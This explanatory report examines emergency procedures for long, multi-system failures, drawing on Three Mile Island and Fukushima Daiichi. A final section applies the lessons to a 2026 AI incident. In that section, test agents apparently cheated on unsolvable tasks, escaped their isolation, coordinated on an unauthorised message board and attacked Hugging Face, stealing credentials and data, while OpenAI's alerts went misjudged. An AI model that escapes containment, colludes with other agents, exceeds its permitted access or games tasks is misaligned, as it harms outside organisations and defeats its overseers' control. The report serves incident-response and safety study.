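# Incident procedures for prolonged and simultaneous multi-system failures

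## What emergency procedures are and what they assume

An emergency procedure is a set of written instructions for people to follow after a system has left its normal state. Hospitals, airlines, chemical works and computer networks have them, and those for nuclear power plants are among the most elaborate. Most cover a brief failure of one system while everything around it keeps working. Outages that last for days and simultaneous failures of several systems are harder to handle. The nuclear industry has studied such failures closely since 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to several reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Its documents are a sensible starting point for planning for such failures in digital or AI systems.

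### Why a shut-down reactor still needs cooling

Most of the heat from nuclear fuel comes from fission, the splitting of uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can stop this reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep it going. The rest of the heat, called decay heat, comes from the radioactive fragments of atoms that have already split, which continue to decay and release heat whatever the operators do.

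It is a small fraction of the reactor's full output, and it fades, but the full output is enormous. A task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reported in July 2011, put a single fuel assembly (a bundle of fuel rods) fresh from a boiling-water reactor at roughly 10 kilowatts. That is a few electric kettles. But the core of Fukushima's Unit 2 held 548 assemblies, which at that rate would give off about 5.5 megawatts, and the heat takes a few years to fall to a few per cent of its starting value. (A unit is one reactor with its own systems; a site may have several.)

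So the cooling has to continue, and most cooling needs electricity. Plants draw alternating current (AC) from the grid and keep diesel generators for when the grid fails. A station blackout is the loss of all AC power, from both the grid and the plant's own generators. NRC's *Item A-44*, once on the regulator's list of unresolved safety issues, explains that many of the systems that remove decay heat depend on AC power, so a blackout can end in severe core damage. The concern was based partly on experience, since plants had reported numerous emergency diesels that failed to start or keep running.

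Whatever else goes wrong, the staff have to keep water on the core, preserve the containment and cool the spent fuel. The containment is the sealed structure around the reactor and the last barrier between the fuel's radioactivity and the outside world. Overheated fuel makes it harder to preserve because the fuel's zirconium cladding reacts with water and gives off hydrogen, which can explode. The spent fuel sits in pools of water and is easy to forget. The NRC task force warned that when a plant has just moved its whole core into the pool for maintenance, a pool without cooling could boil within several hours and begin to expose the fuel in as little as 10 hours. US licences at the time did not require any working electrical power system while the whole core was in the pool.

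The time available, called the coping time, is how long people can keep up an essential function, or tolerate its loss, before serious harm begins. US rules require each plant to show that it can cope with a station blackout for a specified period or to provide an extra power source. The regulator's accepted method can give a period of 2 to 16 hours, and the result for every operating plant was between 4 and 8 hours. The inputs include how reliable the plant's generators are, how often the grid is likely to fail, and how long it will probably take to recover. The method includes high winds and snow as causes of grid failure, but not earthquakes or floods. It also does not account for the chance that whatever brought down the grid will damage the generators.

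### The nuclear documents

Designers choose a list of hypothetical accidents and build the plant to withstand them. A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than any on that list. US plants have three sets of emergency documents to cover both kinds of event. The industry wrote them at different times for different purposes, so they do not fit together especially well.

Emergency operating procedures (EOPs) are the step-by-step instructions that control-room staff follow once a plant has left its normal limits. The shift supervisor, who holds a senior operator's licence, directs the work from the control room. EOPs are the most prescriptive and best rehearsed of the nuclear documents. The regulator requires them, and operators take written and simulator examinations on them. Their present form dates from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Vayssier (2012) explains in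 *Present Day EOPs and SAMG* that earlier EOPs began from a correct diagnosis of what had gone wrong, but the operators at Three Mile Island had lost track of what was happening. The industry responded with symptom-based procedures, which start from what staff can observe and do not require them to diagnose the cause first. EOPs typically stop applying once core cooling has failed, which in a pressurised-water reactor might mean a temperature above 649 °C where the water leaves the core.

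Severe accident management guidelines (SAMG) are looser guidance for the period after that, when fuel damage has begun or soon will. Command moves to a technical support centre, where engineers weigh the options and advise the operators. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) explains that the guidance is looser because a melting core behaves in ways too complex, and too dependent on timing, to predict fully. The guidelines therefore offer ways to judge the plant's condition, choose an action and check whether it worked. The priority also shifts from saving the core, as under the EOPs, to keeping the radioactivity contained, if necessary at the core's expense.

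Vayssier explains that change of goal with the *Titanic*. The captain did the normal thing and turned to avoid the iceberg, but it tore open five compartments, and the ship could float with only four flooded. Vayssier says that hitting the iceberg head-on would have ruined the bow but saved the passengers. He traces SAMG to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, while the NRC task force traces them to research that followed Three Mile Island. In the United States, SAMG were still a voluntary industry programme in 2014, according to the National Research Council.

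Extensive damage mitigation guidelines (EDMG) were a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2002 the regulator, fearing that an airliner could be flown into a reactor building, ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site to fire or explosion. The industry's guidance assumed no AC power, no battery power, no access to the control room and no means of monitoring or controlling the plant. EDMG provide a "toolbox", in the National Research Council's word, of improvised methods, such as releasing steam pressure by hand and then feeding in water with a portable pump. The industry meant them for use when the normal chain of command has broken down and nobody can use the EOPs, so staff at any of several control and emergency centres may make the decisions. EDMG are compulsory, but in 2011 they were only a small part of operators' formal training. After Fukushima the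 industry greatly expanded on the portable-pump idea with FLEX, its programme of portable equipment and procedures for long losses of power and cooling.

### The incident playbook

For organisations that run digital systems, the emergency procedure is the incident playbook, a written plan for when a digital or AI system fails, comes under attack or behaves dangerously. The steps are usually to prepare, detect, contain and recover. A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described them as a four-phase cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards, which fed improvements into the next round of preparation.

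NIST replaced that guide in April 2025 with Revision 3 of its Special Publication 800-61. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover the policies, inventories and safeguards that an organisation needs beforehand. Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself, and organisations apply lessons throughout instead of waiting for the end. Nelson and colleagues attribute the redesign to changes in incidents since 2012, when they were relatively rare and narrow and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

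The response to a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, follows roughly this order. Responders confirm that an incident has happened, estimate how bad it is and perhaps name a lead. They isolate the infected machines to stop the damage spreading, then delete the malicious software and shut the accounts through which it entered. They check the backups for tampering before restoring from them, bring essential services back in the right order, and declare the incident over using criteria set in advance. Nelson and colleagues also suggest considering how long each containment measure can stay in place, since some emergency workarounds must be removed within hours.

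This guidance is far less prescriptive than an EOP. Nelson and colleagues argue that technical details change too often for a fixed publication, so they recommend outcomes and leave the steps to each organisation. They advise writing procedures for the most common types of incident. Responders using such a playbook need to know early on which type they are facing, much as operators did with the EOPs used before Three Mile Island. The guide covers only cybersecurity incidents, not other mishaps such as power failures and natural disasters.

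### What the documents take for granted

These documents differ, but they tend to share four assumptions: only one system has failed, it will be back soon, the instruments and communications still work, and help is on its way. An invented example shows how each can be wrong. A clinic keeps its patient records on a server in the basement, and one night the basement floods. Under the clinic's one-page procedure for a server failure, staff check the status screen, call the IT contractor, and use paper forms until the contractor has restored the records, which should take four hours. The paper forms are a fallback, a simpler system or manual method that people use while the main one is unavailable.

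The page covers only the server, but the water has also reached the telephone exchange and the controller for the medicine cupboards, so the staff have a plan for one of three failures. Nuclear planners also assumed that only one unit would be damaged at a time. The guidance for EDMG called for enough equipment to deal with one damaged unit, and Vayssier observes that sites with several units often counted on borrowing power and water from an undamaged one. Yet 36 of the 65 US sites had more than one unit in 2011. In NIST's guide, which is better on this point, Nelson and colleagues expect several incidents at once and tell organisations to rank them by factors such as the importance of the affected system and the prospects of recovery, rather than take them in order of arrival.

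Time limits in procedures often rest on optimistic guesses about repairs. Vayssier found that plants often allowed 2 hours to restore AC power, but he thinks a whole day is more realistic for getting a diesel generator back. He also found that regulators often asked for defined countermeasures only for the first 24 hours after a core melt, but he thinks weeks or months is more realistic for a damaged core. The 2-hour allowance applied at Maanshan in Taiwan, which had a station blackout in 2001. He writes that the operators got through it only by "hard work and sheer luck".

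The clinic's status screen and phones both run on the flooded network, so nobody can tell what is down or call the contractor. The backup machine upstairs is dry, but the contractor can normally reach it only through the same network. A separate mobile link would have provided out-of-band access, a way to reach and control a system without relying on that system or its network. At a nuclear plant, the instruments run on batteries that need AC power to recharge, so a long blackout drains the batteries and disables nearly all the instruments and controls.

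Vayssier sees a deeper flaw, which is that EOPs and SAMG rely on the same instruments, power, pumps and water. He argues that a core melt is so unlikely while these all work that SAMG add little, and that staff cannot carry SAMG out when they fail. One widely used version starts with an instruction to fill the steam generators, though staff would probably be using it because they lacked water. He exempts only EDMG from this criticism. He answers the apparent counterexample of Three Mile Island, where the equipment was available but staff misunderstood the situation, by saying that symptom-based EOPs have since dealt with that case. His argument seems right about long blackouts, and it also applies to digital systems. Nelson and colleagues rely on central log servers, automatic alerts and ticketing software, any of which an incident might disable. They do single out one such dependency, advising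 that a procedure be kept for rebuilding the main login system in an emergency.

By the time a nurse gets through to the contractor, he has thirty other flooded customers and the road is closed. Vayssier raises the same difficulty for nuclear sites. Heavy equipment may have to come by helicopter, perhaps through a radioactive cloud, and the army or a neighbouring country may have other priorities, so he wants contracts in place beforehand. An international group of regulators has since told plants to stop relying on any of the four assumptions. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Accident Management Insights after the Fukushima Daiichi NPP Accident* (2014) asks that severe accident management guidelines allow for badly damaged infrastructure, communications disrupted up to national level, long accidents, and accidents that strike several units and nearby industrial plants together.

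### Long outages, simultaneous failures and cascades

The clinic's flood combines several kinds of problems that planners need to distinguish, because they call for different preparations. A long outage is one that outlasts the coping time, even if only one function is missing. Planners can prepare for one with supplies, relief staff and a fallback that people can keep going for days.

In a simultaneous failure, several systems are down at once, and people and equipment run short. Often the systems have failed from one shared cause, which is called a common-cause failure. Spares give little protection against a common cause if they are kept in the same basement as the equipment they back up. For power supplies, US federal regulations require an alternate AC source for a station blackout to have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with the grid or the plant's emergency generators (eCFR,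 *§ 50.2 Definitions*).

A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes the next, so the failures happen in order and sometimes leave time to act. In a station blackout, for example, the loss of AC power stops the battery chargers. Over some hours the batteries can drain, and then the instruments lose power and valves that need electricity no longer respond to the control room. Staff can stop the cascade if they get a portable generator to the chargers before the instruments fail. A single flood can also cause simultaneous failures that set off a cascade and last for a week.

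Nobody can write a procedure for every sequence of events that leads to a multi-system failure, but many sequences lead to the same losses. A damage state is the set of functions that a procedure assumes are lost, whatever the cause. "No AC power, no batteries, no control room" is a damage state that an aircraft, a fire or a tsunami could each bring about. EDMG come close to this way of planning, but an assumed cause still influenced them. Their methods would have been useful in a flood, but the planners had fires and explosions in mind when they decided where to keep the pumps. They required only that the store stand more than 91 metres from the equipment that a blast might destroy, not that it be protected against floods or earthquakes.

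## What Three Mile Island and Fukushima revealed

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi tested emergency procedures in nearly opposite ways. The operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 had enough working equipment to save the core, but they misread the plant's condition and turned the equipment down. At Fukushima in 2011, very little of the equipment worked, although the operators knew roughly what to do.

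### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the fault was serious, but the designers had foreseen it. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started. However, someone had left the valves in the backup pipes closed, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Meanwhile, the pressure in the reactor had risen and a relief valve had opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

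A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the electrical signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They also expected a leak to lower both the pressure and the water level in the pressuriser, a tank whose level they used to judge how much water the reactor held. The pressure fell, but the level rose because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser. The operators concluded that they had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps, and about half of the core melted. The pumps had started automatically and would probably have saved the core if left alone.

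The procedures of the time required operators to diagnose the fault first, and each procedure covered a single fault. At Three Mile Island, the symptoms of several faults overlapped and together indicated the wrong procedure.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) concluded that the industry had neglected the human side of preventing and handling accidents. Designers had tried to build a fail-safe machine, with automatic systems and interlocks that left operators little to do in the first minutes. The task force compared this with road safety, where the government had demanded better brakes, tyres and seat belts but had done much less about drivers. It wanted operators who understood the plant well enough to diagnose a problem and recognise when a safety system was not working. Symptom-based procedures later made diagnosis less important,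 but operators still needed to know whether their safety systems were working. At Fukushima, they often could not tell.

The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, began during a planned test at Unit 4 of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The planners treated this as an electrical experiment and gave little thought to the reactor. The staff disabled safety systems and ran the reactor with fewer control rods in the core than the rules required. They could not learn from the rules how dangerous this was in a reactor whose power could briefly rise when the rods went in. After the explosion, Unit 3 kept running for more than three hours, although it shared a building with Unit 4 and there were fires on the roofs. Units 1 and 2 ran for about another day.

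### Fukushima Daiichi loses its power

On 11 March 2011, Units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and the other three units were out of service for maintenance. When the earthquake struck at 14:46, the running reactors shut down automatically. The shaking cut the plant off from the grid, and the diesel generators started within about a minute. For the next 45 minutes or so, the operators cooled the reactors using their ordinary procedures.

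The first tsunami wave arrived at 15:27 and the second about ten minutes later. They flooded generators, switchboards and batteries. Units 1 to 5 lost AC power within minutes. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost the direct current (DC) power from their batteries. Unit 3's batteries stayed dry and lasted about a day and a half. At Unit 6, one air-cooled generator stood above the flood and kept running.

The times below are from *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014), a chapter of the National Research Council's study of the accident. The core damage times are estimates because nobody could measure the damage directly.

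| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC power lost | 15:37, 11 March | 15:41, 11 March | About 15:37, 11 March |
| Battery power lost | 15:46, 11 March | 15:46, 11 March | About 03:00, 13 March |
| Installed cooling stopped | When the power failed | About 13:30, 14 March | 02:45, 13 March |
| Core damage began | 19:00–22:00, 11 March | 18:00, 14 March – 04:00, 15 March | 03:00–07:00, 13 March |
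| First water from fire engines | 05:46, 12 March | About 20:00, 14 March | 09:25, 13 March |
| Hydrogen explosion | 15:36, 12 March | None | 11:01, 14 March |

The operators of Fukushima Daiichi Units 1 and 2 read their emergency procedures by flashlight. The severe accident procedures covered only causes inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis. They also did not cover the loss of all AC and DC power, and they were written on the assumption that staff could read the gauges and use the switches in the control room. The plan for a unit that lost power was to draw it from the neighboring unit, but that unit had lost power too.

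The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, directed the response from an emergency centre in an earthquake-resistant building. The computer display that should have shown him the reactors' condition had failed, so control-room staff read out figures over a single telephone line and Yoshida's staff copied them onto whiteboards.

### Why it was hard to get water in

The fallback was to pump water into the reactors with a diesel fire pump or with fire engines. Yoshida ordered preparations for both at about 17:10, although the plant's accident procedures included only the diesel pump. Both kinds of pump work only against low pressure. A fire engine can inject water against about 1 megapascal (MPa), ten times atmospheric pressure, but a reactor that has recently shut down may be at 7 MPa.

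The operators therefore had to open the reactor's relief valves first. This sends steam into a pool of water inside the containment, where it condenses, and the pressure in the reactor drops. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned* (2014) warns that a large part of the reactor's water can boil away as this happens, so the pump has to be ready to replace it before the fuel overheats. As the pool warms up, it condenses less steam, and pressure builds up in the containment. Unless the operators vent the containment to the atmosphere, the pressure in the reactor can again rise too high for the pump to inject water.

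Relieving reactor pressure and venting containment is a delicate sequence even when a plant has power. At Fukushima Daiichi, the relief valves needed battery power and the main vent valves needed compressed air. The procedures called for staff to operate the vents from the control room, but the control room for Units 1 and 2 had lost power.

### Unit 1 and the isolation condenser

Unit 1 had two isolation condensers. The American Nuclear Society describes these as large heat exchangers above the reactor that remove decay heat when the reactor is cut off from its turbine. Steam rises into the condenser, turns back into water and runs down into the reactor. This cycle can continue indefinitely as long as the valves are open and people keep refilling the water around the pipes, so the system is well suited to a long blackout.

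Both condensers started after the earthquake. They cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55 °C per hour, so the operators switched both off and then ran one intermittently, as the procedure required. When the tsunami cut the power, a safety feature shut the condensers off. The circuit that controls the valves closes them if a pipe breaks, and it does the same if its own power supply fails. Each condenser had four valves, two of them inside the containment, where nobody could reach them. Those two needed AC power to move and took 20 to 30 seconds to close. Whether they closed fully depended on which power supply failed first. They seem to have closed most of the way.

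The operators did not know this, because the panel lights that showed valve positions were out, and at first they assumed that the condenser was running. Kobayashi, in *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency*, describes a missed chance to correct the mistake. At 17:15 a member of the technical team announced to the emergency centre that Unit 1's water could fall to the top of the fuel within an hour, which suggested that the condenser was off. Yoshida later told investigators, "I didn't hear it". Twenty-seven people were around the table, and the leaders of twelve teams were taking turns at the microphone to give the reports that the manual required. The warning came between routine announcements, such as one about arranging buses.

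At about 18:00 some battery power returned, and the panel lights showed that the outer valves had closed. The operators reopened them at 18:18, heard steam, saw a plume, and told the emergency centre that the condenser was working. At 18:25 they closed one of the valves again without telling the emergency centre, for reasons that are still unclear. By 18:30 they were convinced that the condenser was not working. Kobayashi writes that this view never reached the emergency centre as the control room's agreed judgement.

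Staff in the emergency centre believed for five more hours that the condenser was working. The diesel fire pump was ready at 20:50, but the reactor's pressure was still too high for it. The operators asked for batteries to open the relief valves, but the person who took the request did not realise it was urgent, and nobody acted on it for several hours. At 21:19 a gauge showed the water 20 centimetres above the fuel, but the reading was probably wrong. Yoshida and his staff did not fully understand that the condenser was off until 23:50. The National Research Council estimated that core damage had begun two to five hours earlier.

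Around midnight the operators began preparing to vent the containment. The written procedure required power, so they studied drawings to work out which valves people could open by hand. Three teams of two went in, in turn. All were supervisors and older workers, because the managers had refused younger volunteers due to the radiation. The first team completed its task, but radiation forced the other two teams back. Venting finally began at 14:30 on 12 March, after workers had found and installed an air compressor. By then the pressure in the containment was almost twice the design pressure. Fire engines had been supplying fresh water since 05:46, but only a fraction reached the reactor. The overheated fuel had also been producing hydrogen, which leaked from the containment into the surrounding building and exploded at 15:36.

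### Unit 3 gives up a working pump

Unit 3 still had its batteries, so its operators could see the water level and control a pump driven by the reactor's steam. They switched off everything they could spare so that the batteries would last longer. The pump ran for about 20 hours, until 11:36 on 12 March, and a second steam-driven pump started an hour later.

That evening the water-level gauge lost power. The operators worried that the second pump, which was turning slowly, might break and leak steam. They decided to stop it, open the relief valves and switch to the diesel fire pump. They stopped it at 02:45 on 13 March, but the relief valves did not open. The second pump did not restart either, probably because the batteries were flat. The operators had shut down a working system before making sure they could use its replacement. The diesel pump might not have worked anyway, because it could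 reach only about 0.5 MPa and the pressure in the reactor was rising fast.

The operators had told their colleagues in the emergency centre about the plan, but the colleagues had not told Yoshida. He learned at 03:55 that the pump had stopped, but someone in the noisy room misheard the Japanese for "manually" as "automatically". The stop therefore sounded routine, because the pump was designed to switch itself on and off. Work on a water line for the fire engines started only after this news. Workers took almost two hours to collect batteries from their own cars and another hour to connect them. The pressure dropped suddenly at about 09:00 for unknown reasons, and fresh water went in from 09:25, after the core had gone without cooling for more than six hours.

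INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), a review by the US nuclear industry's safety institute, advises staff to change the cooling method only when they have a clear strategy for establishing the next one. This advice would have been hard to follow at Unit 3, where operators had no gauge, a pump they distrusted and no written guidance for choosing between two bad options.

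### Unit 2 runs on luck

Unit 2's operators started its steam-driven pump at 15:39, two minutes before the AC power failed. The pump had the same kind of fail-safe logic as Unit 1's condensers, but Unit 2's power supplies happened to fail in an order that left the valves open, and the pump ran for almost three days without anyone controlling it.

At first nobody knew that Unit 2's pump was running. The emergency centre thought Unit 2 was in more danger than Unit 1 and concentrated on it while Unit 1's core was overheating. At about 22:00 on 11 March, workers went into the reactor building to read a gauge and found 3.4 metres of water above Unit 2's fuel. Once the staff were confident the pump was working, they turned to Unit 1 and then to Unit 3. After about 04:00 on 12 March, they did not check the pump again for two days.

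On the first evening, workers had opened the valves that would let in water from the fire engines, which was fortunate because radiation later made long visits to the reactor buildings impossible. They had also lined up a vent. But Unit 3's explosion at 11:01 on 14 March wrecked the fire engines and hoses and closed the vent valve, according to Yamaguchi's *Close Look at the Accident in Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Plant*, written four months after the accident. Unit 2's pump stopped about two and a half hours after the explosion.

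The staff needed 12-volt batteries for the relief valves but had received 2-volt ones, so they again took batteries from their cars. The president of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant, ordered Yoshida to lower the reactor's pressure without waiting for Unit 2 to be vented. The relief valves opened at about 18:00, and much of the water boiled off, leaving the fuel dry. Seawater began to flow in shortly before 20:00. The staff never managed to vent Unit 2, and for long periods the reactor's pressure was too high for the fire engines to pump water in.

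### How the units affected each other

The explosions did much of their harm by destroying work in progress. During the first night, about 40 people spent four or five hours laying more than a ton of power cable in the dark, evacuating whenever a new tsunami warning came. By the next afternoon, generator trucks were supplying power and one of Unit 1's own injection systems was ready. Unit 1 then exploded, damaging that system's electrical equipment, the seawater hoses and the cables meant for Unit 3. Seawater did not reach Unit 1 until 19:04, three and a half hours after the explosion. Unit 3's explosion damaged the preparations at Unit 2 and ruined the pit that had supplied the fire engines with seawater.

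Unit 4 exploded at 06:14 on 15 March, although its reactor contained no fuel. Staff first feared that its spent fuel pool had boiled dry and the fuel was giving off hydrogen, which would have meant a large release with no containment around it. But the hydrogen had probably come from Unit 3, whose ventilation system was connected to Unit 4's. The pattern of damage suggests that the gas flowed backwards through Unit 4's filters into the building. About 650 people left the site temporarily after the explosion, and roughly 70 stayed to look after six units.

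Unit 1's explosion knocked a large panel out of the wall of Unit 2's building, which may have helped by letting hydrogen escape instead of building up inside. The National Research Council considers this plausible but unproven.

The units also needed the same mobile equipment and staff at the same time. Until late on 14 March, all the available fire engines were in use at Units 1 and 3. Even when more arrived, the seawater pit had no room for another suction hose and not enough water for two reactors. The staffing plan assumed operators from one unit could cover for another, and it did not provide for an emergency lasting days. The first shift stayed on through the next three shifts, and the shift manager was there for two or three days without a break.

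Power from Unit 6 greatly helped Unit 5. Planners had installed a cable between the two units for use in an accident, and by 05:00 on 12 March it was carrying power from Unit 6's surviving generator to Unit 5. Workers at Unit 5 also had to improvise, for example by prying open a nitrogen line to a vent valve, and luckily its fuel was giving off relatively little heat. Both reactors were in cold shutdown by 20 March.

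### Better procedures or a better plant

Some of these failures had little to do with procedures. INPO estimated the tsunami's height at 14 to 15 metres. The plant was designed for about 6 metres, and the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above the sea. The National Research Council blamed TEPCO and the Japanese regulator for leaving critical equipment exposed to flooding despite mounting evidence that the plant's assumed tsunami height was too low. A higher sea wall, or generators and batteries on higher ground, might have prevented most of the failures the operators then faced.

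TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) largely accepts this. In it, the company admits that it had not properly considered common-cause failures from earthquakes and tsunamis, and that its emergency organisation was not designed for a real severe accident or for simultaneous accidents at several reactors. It had relied on duplicate safety equipment, and now planned to use different kinds of equipment in different places. These admissions carry more weight because TEPCO was no longer merely defending its record, as critics said it had done in its report the previous year.

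TEPCO could also have had better procedures. Some of what its staff improvised, such as injecting water with fire engines and running gauges on spare batteries, resembled measures that the extensive damage mitigation guidelines already required at US plants. TEPCO said that Japanese utilities had no access to information about these measures. But the US regulator had shared some of it with the Japanese authorities, and more became public in 2009. In its 2013 report, TEPCO listed its failure to learn from the US measures as a shortcoming.

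Sources disagree about how much improved procedures alone could have achieved. Narabayashi argues that the accident would soon have been over if an isolation condenser had kept running, which may be right but is mostly an argument about design. Once the power was gone and the inner valves had closed, the operators could not have reopened them under any procedure. A good procedure could have required the operators to assume that the condenser was off and start lowering the pressure at once, but they would have had very little time. TEPCO later estimated that core damage began at about 18:50, some three hours after the power failed. The National Research Council warns that without AC or DC power there may be too little time to connect backup batteries, even if they are already on site.

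Yamaguchi puts the turning point later, at the failure to prevent Unit 1's hydrogen explosion. He thinks the rest of the accident would have gone very differently without that explosion. On this view, procedures have a larger role, at least in principle. After the explosion, the staff considered removing panels from the other reactor buildings or cutting holes in them with a water jet, but radiation and the danger of another explosion ruled out both. TEPCO did make holes in the roofs of Units 5 and 6 a week later. A procedure for opening the buildings would have had to take effect before anyone saw signs of a leak, and the staff had not expected hydrogen to explode in the buildings.

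The case that procedures could have helped is strongest at Units 3 and 2, where installed pumps gave the staff about 35 and 70 hours, respectively, to prepare. The Japanese government's investigators thought that lowering Unit 3's pressure much earlier, and getting the fire engines to work smoothly, might have slowed the damage and reduced the radiation, but even there they warned against a hasty conclusion. INPO also objects to using hindsight to imply that different actions by the staff could have completely prevented the outcome. A sceptic might discount INPO's review because TEPCO requested it and checked it for accuracy, but the government's investigators were no more confident.

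Kobayashi offers a different explanation, calling the accident "a defeat of logistics". Supplies arrived late, and the staff could not operate some of the equipment that did arrive. On 13 March, managers ordered two tons of ice to cool the plant before working out how to use it. A helicopter flew the ice to Fukushima Daini, a sister plant nearby, where it melted. Two of TEPCO's former team leaders said that in drills before the accident, staff had been like actors following a script. If Kobayashi is right, a better document would have helped only if the staff also had equipment that fitted and practice in using it.

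Better procedures would probably not have saved Unit 1's core. At Units 2 and 3, they would have had a reasonable chance of preventing the damage or at least reducing the release, if the equipment had also been available. Keeping some power would have made a bigger difference. Fukushima Daini belonged to the same company, and its operators presumably had the same training. It kept one outside power line and its batteries, and the existing procedures were enough to shut down all four of its reactors safely.

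### The gaps

The table separates gaps in procedures from gaps in design, though the two overlap somewhat. For example, better instructions could have warned operators about the fail-safe valves, and a better design could have let them open the vents without power.

| Gap | What planners assumed | What happened | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Operators can identify the accident first | At Three Mile Island, overlapping faults hid the leak | Operators cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted |
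| Procedure | Gauges and controls work | Fukushima's Units 1 and 2 lost both | The emergency centre took eight hours to learn that Unit 1's condenser was off |
| Procedure | Staff can vent from the control room | They had no power and too little compressed air | Unit 1 vented about 14 hours after preparations began, and Unit 2 never did |
| Procedure | The next cooling method will be available when needed | Unit 3's relief valves would not open after operators stopped its pump | More than six hours without cooling |
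| Procedure | Only one unit is in trouble, and its neighbours can help | Three reactors needed the same fire engines, seawater and managers | Staff left Unit 2's pump unchecked for two days and got water in too late |
| Procedure | The emergency will be short | It lasted for days | The first shift stayed on through the next three |
| Design | A tsunami will be no higher than about 6 metres | It reached 14 to 15 metres | Five units lost AC power, and three of them lost their batteries at once |
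| Design | Closing the condenser valves is safe when the control circuit loses power | The circuit shut off Unit 1's condensers | Unit 1 lost its cooling almost immediately |
| Design | Neighbouring units can safely share ventilation | Hydrogen from Unit 3 probably flowed into Unit 4 | Unit 4 exploded, and most of the staff left for a time |

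## AI incidents in 2026 and what AI playbooks cover

The AI incidents of 2026 did far less harm than a reactor accident, but the largest ran for days and involved several organisations before anyone worked out its cause. That incident began with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. Researchers and governments had already published AI incident playbooks, mostly for bigger disasters.

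### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be unusually persistent and never meant to release it. The test, called ExploitGym, ran without some of the usual safeguards to show the models' full abilities. An isolated environment was supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

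According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some of these may have been impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found each other in the process. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They estimate in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

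The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday afternoon (UTC), and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several clusters, or groups of linked machines. They copied credentials, private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face would have had to respond overnight at a weekend to stop them at one machine.

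Hugging Face discovered the attack without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts and that a combination of signals revealed the intruder. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", so the discovery was probably on Monday the 13th. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later account, the last of the intruder's roughly 17,600 actions came at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team had cut network access.

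By then the attack was already much weaker. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it had not stopped the runs in response.

Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. They also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. To work out what the intruder had done, they needed an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. The commercial models they tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending any stolen credentials outside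 the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check such a fallback before they need it.

### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several earlier chances to realise that something was wrong. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
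| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff learned of Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
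| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and realised that its agents were probably the attackers |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack, and the responders correctly identified its source but misjudged how much it mattered. ExploitGym was a hacking test, so some hacking was to be expected, and they had to decide how much was too much. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours require escalation, which suggests the on-call staff had no clear rule to apply. Their situation was closer to Three Mile Island than to Fukushima, because the instruments worked but people misjudged what the readings meant.

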